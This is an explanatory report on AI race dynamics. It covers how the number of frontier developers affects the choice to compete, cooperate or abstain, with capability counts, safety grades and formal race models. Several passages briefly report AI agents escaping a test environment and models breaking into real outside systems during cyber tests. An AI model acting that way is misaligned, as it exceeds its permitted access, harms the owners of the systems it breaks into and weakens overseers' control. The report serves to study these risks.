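# Competing, cooperating or abstaining: how the number of AI developers changes the choice for safety-minded actors

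## What choice do safety-minded actors face, and why does the number of developers matter?

Developers are organisations that build general-purpose AI models, the kind that write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. They have very large amounts of computing power and the staff to use it. A frontier developer is one whose best model is among the most capable in the world at the time, and a near-frontier developer trails the frontier by months, not years. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a careers guide for people who want to reduce risks from AI, defines the leading companies as those that have made the most capable models so far and also seem likely to keep doing so.

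Many people who build AI models think the models could cause a catastrophe, either because someone uses one to make a weapon or because people lose control of the AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at the developer Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. A safety-minded actor is anyone who gives heavy weight to preventing such a catastrophe when deciding what to do.

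Safety-minded actors disagree sharply about what to do. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark sorts them into two camps. One wants to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before somebody worse does, while the other wants nobody to race to it. The division is useful but a little coarse, since a person can oppose racing and still want to build, as long as everyone builds slowly. It is easier to think of three choices: compete, cooperate or abstain.

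### The three choices and who makes them

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, chose to compete, and he explains why in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a "sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI, he argues, the danger depends heavily on how they build it, and a careful company can improve how it is built by being one of them. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they have to match its good practices if they want to hire the same people. Amodei calls this the race to the top. He admits that the company can do more to raise others' standards when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

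On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that frontier developers cooperate by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wanted the limits to be shared so that cautious developers would not fall behind, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had suspended work on its strongest models in September, when one of its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment, and said that doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit.

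Cooperation can go as far as ceasing to compete. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger for this promise would have been a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Euronews (2026) noted that the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 contain no such promise. Sharing the results of safety research is a much less demanding form of cooperation, and a developer can do it without slowing down.

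Jacob Coxon chose to abstain. After three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, Coxon resigned in September 2026 to leave the industry altogether, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In Coxon's account, which Nolan quotes, Anthropic's staff understand the danger well but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. This is Amodei's case for competing, described by someone who no longer believes it. People who abstain can still work on AI risk without building frontier models, at government institutes, non-profit research groups and universities.

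The choices overlap in practice. Amodei runs a frontier developer and also asks for rules that would slow it. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), set out one step that Anthropic would take alone (giving outside evaluators access like that of employees), another that needs the whole industry and a third that needs governments. So the question for an actor is often how much to rely on each choice, and whether relying on one undermines another. For example, a founder who starts a company to gain a say in negotiations also adds another party to them.

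The choice also depends on who is making it. Founders decide before their company exists, when declining is easy. An established developer has investors, customers and staff, so its realistic way to abstain is to slow down or hold back a model. Funders decide whether a new company gets started, and some safety-minded people think their own side has been far too willing to fund them. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that people worried about AI "keep creating" AI companies "and leading investment in them". A single researcher has much less influence but can act quickly and change course later.

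Unlike the other actors, governments can bind every developer in their territory at once. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) mentions recent attempts in the United States to pass legislation suspending AI progress until federal oversight exists. But governments also compete with each other. Amodei argues that declining to build may simply place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the most capable systems as increasingly vital to national interests. A country that binds all its own developers must still choose whether to compete with other countries, cooperate with them or abstain.

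### Why being first may pay, and who bears the danger

Being first brings ordinary commercial rewards, such as customers, revenue and the pick of the best staff. An early lead in AI could also grow, because AI models now help with the research that produces their successors, so the developer with the best model may improve fastest. Some people expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival company or country could resist the winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it is not obvious this would happen, and that an actor who fears an adversary's dominance has the same reason to seek an agreement as to seek a lead.

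A developer can face race pressure without believing in the extreme case. Race pressure is the gain that a developer expects from moving faster or spending less on safety, given what its rivals do. Moving faster and spending less on safety are linked because speed and safety draw on the same staff and chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off, in which speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves it fewer resources for safety. Race pressure also affects everyday release decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, points out that a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

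An AI developer bears only part of the harm it risks causing. If it bore all of it, race pressure would be much less worrying, because the developer would weigh the extra risk against the extra profit and often decide to wait. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, such as factory smoke that harms the neighbours. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply this idea to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A major accident could hurt a large part of society that neither owns the company nor buys from it. The losses could be larger than any company or insurer could cover, and some would fall on future generations, who cannot penalise the company. They therefore expect companies to spend too little on prevention.

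Developers also impose a second externality, on one another, which Gan (2026) calls the hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each developer gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Suppose three developers have equally valuable businesses, and one speeds up in a way that adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. Each then has an expected loss of 1 per cent of its business, so the developer that sped up bears only a third of the industry's loss. With ten equal developers, it would bear a tenth. These fractions leave out the harm to the rest of humanity.

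Unlike factory smoke, which mostly harms other people, a catastrophe would also harm the developer that caused it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from the conflicting incentives this creates. A firm that considers slowing down may expect its competitor to continue at full speed. But a disaster would end every firm's profits, and rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome have sometimes restrained each other. A purely selfish developer could therefore have some reason to want an agreement, even though it has little reason to be careful alone.

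### Comparing with the world where the actor stays out

Judging whether a safety-minded actor should take part requires a counterfactual comparison between the world with the actor in it and the world as it would have been otherwise. The difference is the actor's marginal effect. Knowing that its models are safe, or even safer than everyone else's, isn't enough. Amodei makes this comparison when he argues that Anthropic reduces the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". But nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, which includes whatever its staff, investors and customers would have done instead, and how fast its rivals would have moved without Anthropic behind or ahead of them.

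80,000 Hours argues that "someone else would do it anyway" is a weak reason for a researcher to take a job they doubt is good for the world. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects that person to do it better than the next candidate. High salaries also suggest that companies are short of talented people, so one more recruit probably means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to rely on much, and that ordinary morality gives people strong reason not to do harmful work even when someone else would do it.

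Developers can similarly argue that they add little risk to a field that is already risky, and the number of developers affects how well this argument works. *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes criticism of judging a developer only by this added risk. One participant suggests that with three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, the risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another replies that this need not hold, and imagines three developers who each independently have an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The arithmetic supports the reply. With all three at work, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 99.2 per cent, and with only two it is still 96 per cent. Each developer therefore adds only about three percentage points to the total risk, even though its own chance of causing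 a catastrophe is 80 per cent.

It seems more useful to separate the question of how much one developer changes the total from the question of whether its conduct is acceptable. An actor choosing between competing, cooperating and abstaining needs to know the marginal effect, because that is what the choice changes. But if every developer excuses itself by pointing to the others, the total stays at 99.2 per cent, and only something that moves several of them together will lower it much.

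### From one rival to many

The simplest arguments for and against competing both come from a world with one or two developers. If a single developer, not especially careful, has no close rival, a careful entrant might overtake it. The entrant would then have decided the outcome, if the first to build very powerful AI settles how things go. But entering also starts a race. Without a rival, the leader could spend an extra six months on testing with little risk to its position. Once the entrant arrives, the leader could lose its lead in those months, and the entrant faces the same pressure to hurry.

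A rough calculation shows how the two effects trade off. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if the entrant stays out. Let c be the chance if the entrant joins and arrives first, p its chance of arriving first, and d the amount by which its presence raises the danger when somebody else arrives first. Entry lowers the overall risk when

$$p\,(r - c) > (1 - p)\,d$$

The left side is the benefit of a more careful winner, weighted by how likely the entrant is to win. The right side is the harm from added race pressure. With invented figures of 10 per cent for r, 5 per cent for c and even odds of winning, entry helps if the race makes the other developer less than five percentage points more dangerous. The value of c has to describe how the entrant would behave in a race, which may be much less careful than its founders intended.

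If the entrant is instead the tenth of ten equally strong developers, with r and c unchanged, its chance of winning is one in ten, and entry helps only if it raises the danger from the others by less than about 0.6 percentage points. This lower threshold seems to weaken the case for competing, but a tenth developer probably also adds much less pressure than a second one, because the other nine were already hurrying. Both sides of the inequality shrink as the number of developers grows, and it isn't obvious from reasoning alone which shrinks faster.

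The entrant's chance of deciding the outcome is the first of four quantities that change with the number of developers. Equal strength is a simplifying assumption, so the chance actually depends on how many rivals are close to the frontier and how much they differ in care. An entrant hardly more careful than the developer it displaces gains little by winning. The inequality also assumes that the first developer to arrive decides the outcome. In the example with three reckless developers, any of them could cause the catastrophe no matter who was ahead, so a careful winner would have much less influence than it hoped unless it could use its lead to protect everyone else.

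The second quantity is the race pressure that the entrant adds. Even in a crowded field, the leaders may respond only to their closest rival, so a newcomer would add pressure if it were strong enough to become that rival. The newcomer may also bring in money and talent that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If it takes them from a less careful developer (displacement), the field as a whole may go no faster. In economists' formal models of such races, much depends on how an extra competitor changes everyone else's choice between speed and safety.

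A developer can also influence other companies, and having more rivals could strengthen or weaken that influence. A good practice that spreads does more good, because more companies can copy it. But each rival also has more competitors to watch, and customers and recruits are less likely to use a careful company as the standard for judging the others. Amodei thinks the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, but less powerfully. If an actor has a small chance of winning, much of its reason to compete has to come from this influence, which should be compared with the influence the same people and money could have had outside the company.

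Finally, agreement gets harder as the number of developers grows. The number of relationships to manage rises from one with two developers to forty-five with ten. Each additional developer has to consent and be monitored, and a single developer outside the agreement is enough to give the rest a reason to leave. A law can replace some of that consent, at least within one country. Reducing the number of developers would also make agreement easier, but it could concentrate power, which OpenAI credits competition with helping to prevent. A developer that slows down alone, without an agreement, bears the full commercial cost, while the benefit depends on whether its rivals also slow down or take its place.

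## How many developers are there, and how much do they differ on safety?

At the end of 2026, the three developers at the frontier were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. Counting those three, about seven developers were within six months of the frontier and about eleven within a year. These counts are rough, and a different cut-off or test would change them a lot. Depending on the cut-off, an actor thinking of starting a new developer could see itself as the fourth or the twelfth.

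### Where to draw the line

A developer lags by six months if its best model does about as well as the world's best model did six months earlier. Evaluators estimate lags by combining the results of many tests into one score and tracking how the top score rises, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, a developer seven points behind the top score lags by about six months.

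By mid-2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic both scored about 161 in Epoch AI's data. Google and Meta were less than seven points behind. Four Chinese developers (Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek) and the American company xAI, now SpaceXAI, were between seven and 14 points behind. So there were two developers at the frontier, four within six months of it and at least nine within a year. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Meta's model ran from 151 to 162, which would put it anywhere from nine months behind the leaders to level with them.

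Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, uses a different index and gets a different list. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of developers with a model above 50 points on that index rose from two in early June to six in mid-July. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z.ai and Meta. Google was missing, although it had the third-best developer score in Epoch AI's data. A cut-off of 55 would have left only Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot.

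When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index in late October, Google's best model scored 50 and Anthropic's scored 58. By mid-November, Google had a model at 60, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A single release can turn a near-frontier developer into a frontier one, so any count of frontier developers goes out of date quickly.

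Government evaluators have concentrated on Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. It also found that GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model only four months older at cyberattack and defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

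Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the hardest to place. When it came out in July, it had the third-highest score on Artificial Analysis' index. On Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, it beat OpenAI's best model on 19 and Anthropic's on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). But the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together and found it well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A developer can match the leaders on office work and still be many months behind on a skill that matters for catastrophic risk.

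The table below gives a best guess for each developer. Some scores come from a September ranking by Artificial Analysis that the newsletter The Code reproduced. Artificial Analysis changed its index during the year, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the leader's score from the same month.

| Developer | Country | Evidence | Likely distance in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | First in November (Artificial Analysis) | Frontier |
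| OpenAI | US | Second in November (Artificial Analysis) | Frontier |
| Google | US | Third in November (Artificial Analysis) | Frontier |
| Meta | US | 48 against the leaders' 53 in September (The Code) | Within six months |
| SpaceXAI | US | 54 against the leader's 60 in July (Artificial Analysis) | Within six months |
| Moonshot | China | 46 against the leader's 58 in October (Artificial Analysis) | About six months |
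| Z.ai | China | Four to seven months on cyber tasks in mid-2026 (UK AISI) | About six months |
| Alibaba | China | 40 against the leaders' 53 in September (The Code) | Six months to a year |
| DeepSeek | China | Eight months in April (CAISI) | Six months to a year |
| Mistral | France | No estimate in months | Perhaps a year |
| Amazon | US | No estimate in months | Perhaps a year |

The last two rows are the weakest. Mistral released its Large 4 model in late October. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and The Rundown AI reported that it passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Neither result can be converted into months. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek could each fall on either side of the six-month line, so the middle count could be from five to eight.

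Most of the developers in the lower half of the table release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. There are many more developers beyond those in the table. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. All these lags compare released models. Frontier developers hold back some of their strongest models, so their true lead is probably longer than the published figures.

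### What lets followers keep up

Matching last year's best model gets cheaper very quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate it falls by a factor of about 3.6 in six months. This is the cost of running a model, but training has become cheaper too. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has almost the same score on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek used about a seventh of the computing power to train it. (Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.)

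Part of the saving comes from published methods. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and described how it had trained the model. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Other developers could copy the method, or download the model and train it further. Just knowing that something works also helps a follower, because it can skip the experiments that failed.

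Followers can also copy a stronger model's behaviour through distillation, in which they send it many questions and train their own model on the answers. They need only customer access to the stronger model, not its parameters or training data. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported.

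It isn't clear how much of the catching up is due to distillation. Reuters reported in November that one US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Distillation alone is unlikely to make a follower's model better than the one it copies. But it means that a careful developer that advances the frontier and sells access to its new model probably also speeds up less careful developers behind it.

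### What concentrates the field

Training the best model, however, keeps getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Demand for running AI models also seems to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. A new company without a rich backer can't easily afford to compete. According to the broadcaster DW, American developers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, while US export controls restrict Chinese firms' access to the best chips.

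Computing power doesn't guarantee a lead. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used about fifty times as much computing power to train Grok 4 in 2025 as DeepSeek later used to train V4 Pro, which scored slightly higher. But a developer that wants to be first can't wait nine months for the methods to improve. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months over that period, with an average of seven. High costs at the frontier and falling costs just behind it would produce roughly this pattern, with a few developers leading and many following months behind.

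### Is the gap widening or closing?

The leading developers have moved closer together. GPT-4 held the top score on Epoch AI's index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

The gap between the leading models and the best open-weight models has probably grown a little. Epoch AI estimated it at about three months in October 2025, and at four months, or eight index points, for the period since January 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months of progress. The gap could still be both four months and eight points if the leading models improved unusually fast in early 2026, leaving four-month-old scores well below the top.

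The choice of tests affects the measured gap even more. *How far behind are open models?* uses results from 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that 60 per cent of it relied on private questions or hidden answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12.

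Press estimates of America's AI lead over China varied during 2026. After Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at a record low of about 3 per cent. That percentage can mislead, since 3 per cent of the top score on Epoch AI's index would be five points, or about four months. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The gap in cyber skills doesn't show a clear trend either. UK AISI found that it had narrowed by the summer from an earlier six to ten months, but Epoch AI still measured six to seven months in October.

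It seems safest to plan for a handful of leading developers, with several more matching their capabilities four to ten months later.

### How outside experts grade the developers

The most detailed comparison of developers' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards, each covering the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the areas.

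| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
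| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three developers at the frontier also have the three best grades, which is mildly reassuring, but the best grade is only a C+. No company did better than a D+ on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Of the eight companies the institute also graded in the winter, only Meta improved, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got worse.

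The grades partly measure openness. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company with poor practices from one that publishes little, and that it has to take official reports as truthful. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't return the questionnaire, and returning it is one of the indicators. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on "current harms", an area that depends more on how models perform in tests. So some of the gap between American and Chinese companies' grades probably reflects what they publish. The index also leaves out Amazon and Moonshot, which is one of the strongest developers outside the United States.

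### What developers publish and sign

In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published one. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not, and the institute urges Mistral to publish a full one. The existing frameworks leave developers a lot of discretion. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release if the executives wanted it. The institute found no procedure at xAI that links a breached threshold to a release decision.

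The experts put OpenAI slightly ahead on testing before release because it runs a wider range of tests and uses more outside testers. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed on this measure. Governments now do some of the testing themselves. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request so that officials could assess it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. The White House's voluntary review reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them after release, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

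Incident reporting is patchier. OpenAI regularly publishes accounts of how it disrupted malicious uses of its models, and California has required large developers to report serious incidents since January 2026. At the federal level, a US task force only began to set up a reporting system in October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

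In late 2026, AI developers signed two sets of voluntary safety commitments, but not all of them signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Reuters reported in December. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which commits them to outside testing and shared incident alerts. Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web. No Chinese developer signed the accord, so it leaves out four of the eleven developers in the first table.

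### How their models behave

Published policies don't show whether a developer's safeguards work. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested four developers' safeguards under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All four developers publish a safety framework, but only two had safeguards that held. This gap between developers at or near the frontier matters because a framework is much easier to copy than a safeguard that works.

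Open-weight models generally do worse on safety. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a tracker of how models behave as agents, carrying out tasks on their own, found large differences between them, with open-weight models at the bottom. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but that it might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models.

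The companies with the best grades have had serious incidents too. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, and Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins during tests. The index's experts also criticised Anthropic's military work. The incidents show that even a comparatively careful developer adds risk of its own. They don't prove that the top-graded companies are more dangerous than the rest, because a developer that monitors its models closely and reports what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither.

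Stated priorities can also change as competition grows. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as an erosion of the voluntary system before governments have built anything durable to replace it. Some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do, and these get weaker as the field grows because each new rival is another company whose behaviour could release the developer from its promise.

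## Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

In most formal models of AI races, more competitors make the race more dangerous, although adding a second competitor usually raises the danger far more than adding a tenth. The exceptions come from assumptions that are easy to overlook, such as whether a losing developer can still cause a catastrophe. All the models are much simpler than the real industry, so their exact percentages mean little. The models are more useful for working out which facts about the industry would change the answer.

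### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later ones build on, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. This probability depends only on the winner's level of safety, not the losers'.

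A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e, the enmity between teams, is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1, the weakest team can catch up with the strongest by giving up all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of its own. If µ is 10, doing this closes only a tenth of the gap.

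Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because an organisation can know its own budget and staff without knowing how hard AI is to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the team gains εse/µ in total. The cost is the extra disaster risk ε, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

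$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) when µ is less than en. Otherwise the teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

The number of teams affects the expected harm from cutting corners, not the benefit. Cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or nine. But a team with nine rivals will probably lose, and its carelessness does no harm if it loses. Every team can reason this way, including the eventual winner, whose carelessness can do harm.

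When µ and e are both 1, a single team takes no risk. The risk is 50 per cent with two teams, 80 per cent with five and 90 per cent with ten. The second team adds 50 percentage points, the third adds 17 and the tenth about one. These results formalise the idea that a newcomer to a crowded field adds little pressure because the other teams are already hurrying.

Later teams don't always add less risk than earlier ones, though. If µ is 3 and e is still 1, up to three teams can race with no risk. The fourth raises the risk from zero to 25 per cent, and the fifth adds another 15 points. So the effect of one more team depends on whether the number of teams has already passed µ/e, above which teams in this model start to cut corners.

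### What the teams know about each other

Now suppose every team can see the others' capabilities. The strongest team wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. Let s be the leader's safety level and Δ its lead in capability. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

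A close race is therefore a dangerous one. With e at 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50 per cent risk and a lead of 0.1 means a 90 per cent risk. More teams raise the risk because a crowded field is more likely to contain a close second. The average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks with every team that joins. When µ is at least e, averaging over all the possible gaps gives a total risk of

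$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \frac{(\mu - e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^{n}}$$

In the third case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if that would be more than 1. Weak teams cut corners because they have little chance of winning otherwise, while strong teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases, first when cutting corners helps a lot and rivalry is bitter, then when skill matters more and rivalry is milder.

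| Setting | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Its own capability | 3.0% | 1.3% | 17% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 9.7% | 22% | 38% |

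The fifth row is the exception, with five teams safer than two. With two teams, a team cuts corners only if its capability is below 1.5 out of 5. With five teams, the threshold rises to 3, so individual teams are less careful. But the most capable team always wins, so the winner has cut corners only if every team is below the threshold. The chance of that is 9 per cent with two teams and 7.8 per cent with five. When every team is below the threshold, the best of five is also likely to be closer to it than the best of two, so the average risk the winner takes is one in six instead of one in three. Multiplying the chance that the winner has cut corners by the average risk gives the table's 3.0 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

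This exception holds only while the field is small. In the same setting, the risk is lowest with four teams and rises to 10 per cent with nine. With ten, the capability below which teams cut corners is above the maximum, so even the strongest team cuts them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually helps and that dividing them helps only in very specific situations.

Today's developers are probably closest to the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability, since outside evaluators publish scores for each new model soon after its release. Some information is still private, because developers can't see the stronger models their rivals hold back. If public scores are a good enough guide to rivals' capability, the exception doesn't apply, and each extra team makes the race more dangerous.

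### Dividing a limited budget

A developer needs staff and computing power to reach a given level of safety, so it can't simply choose one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* starts from this constraint and has each firm divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare industries that have the same total resources but divide them among different numbers of firms. With more firms, a larger share of those resources goes to speed. The industry as a whole moves faster, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

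This result assumes a fixed total, so it roughly fits a new developer that hires its staff from existing developers and competes with them for the same investors and chips. It doesn't directly cover a company that brings new money into AI, because the other developers still have as much as they had before.

There is also a critical number of firms above which reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, and yet the firms keep racing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm values being first to a safe AGI at 10 and a catastrophe at −100. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, arriving first is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. If competition pushes the chance up to 12 per cent, arriving first is worth −3.2, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if it drops out and a rival gets there with the same 12 per cent risk, it can expect −12, so it keeps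 racing. With these figures, the critical number is the one at which the risk passes about 9 per cent.

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, puts it more simply in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). Since a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, Dziuda says, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, in which firms choose when to invest. It calls the conditions under which competition makes firms deploy as fast as possible, despite an expected loss, the "suicide region", and finds that even the threat of an existential catastrophe doesn't necessarily restrain them.

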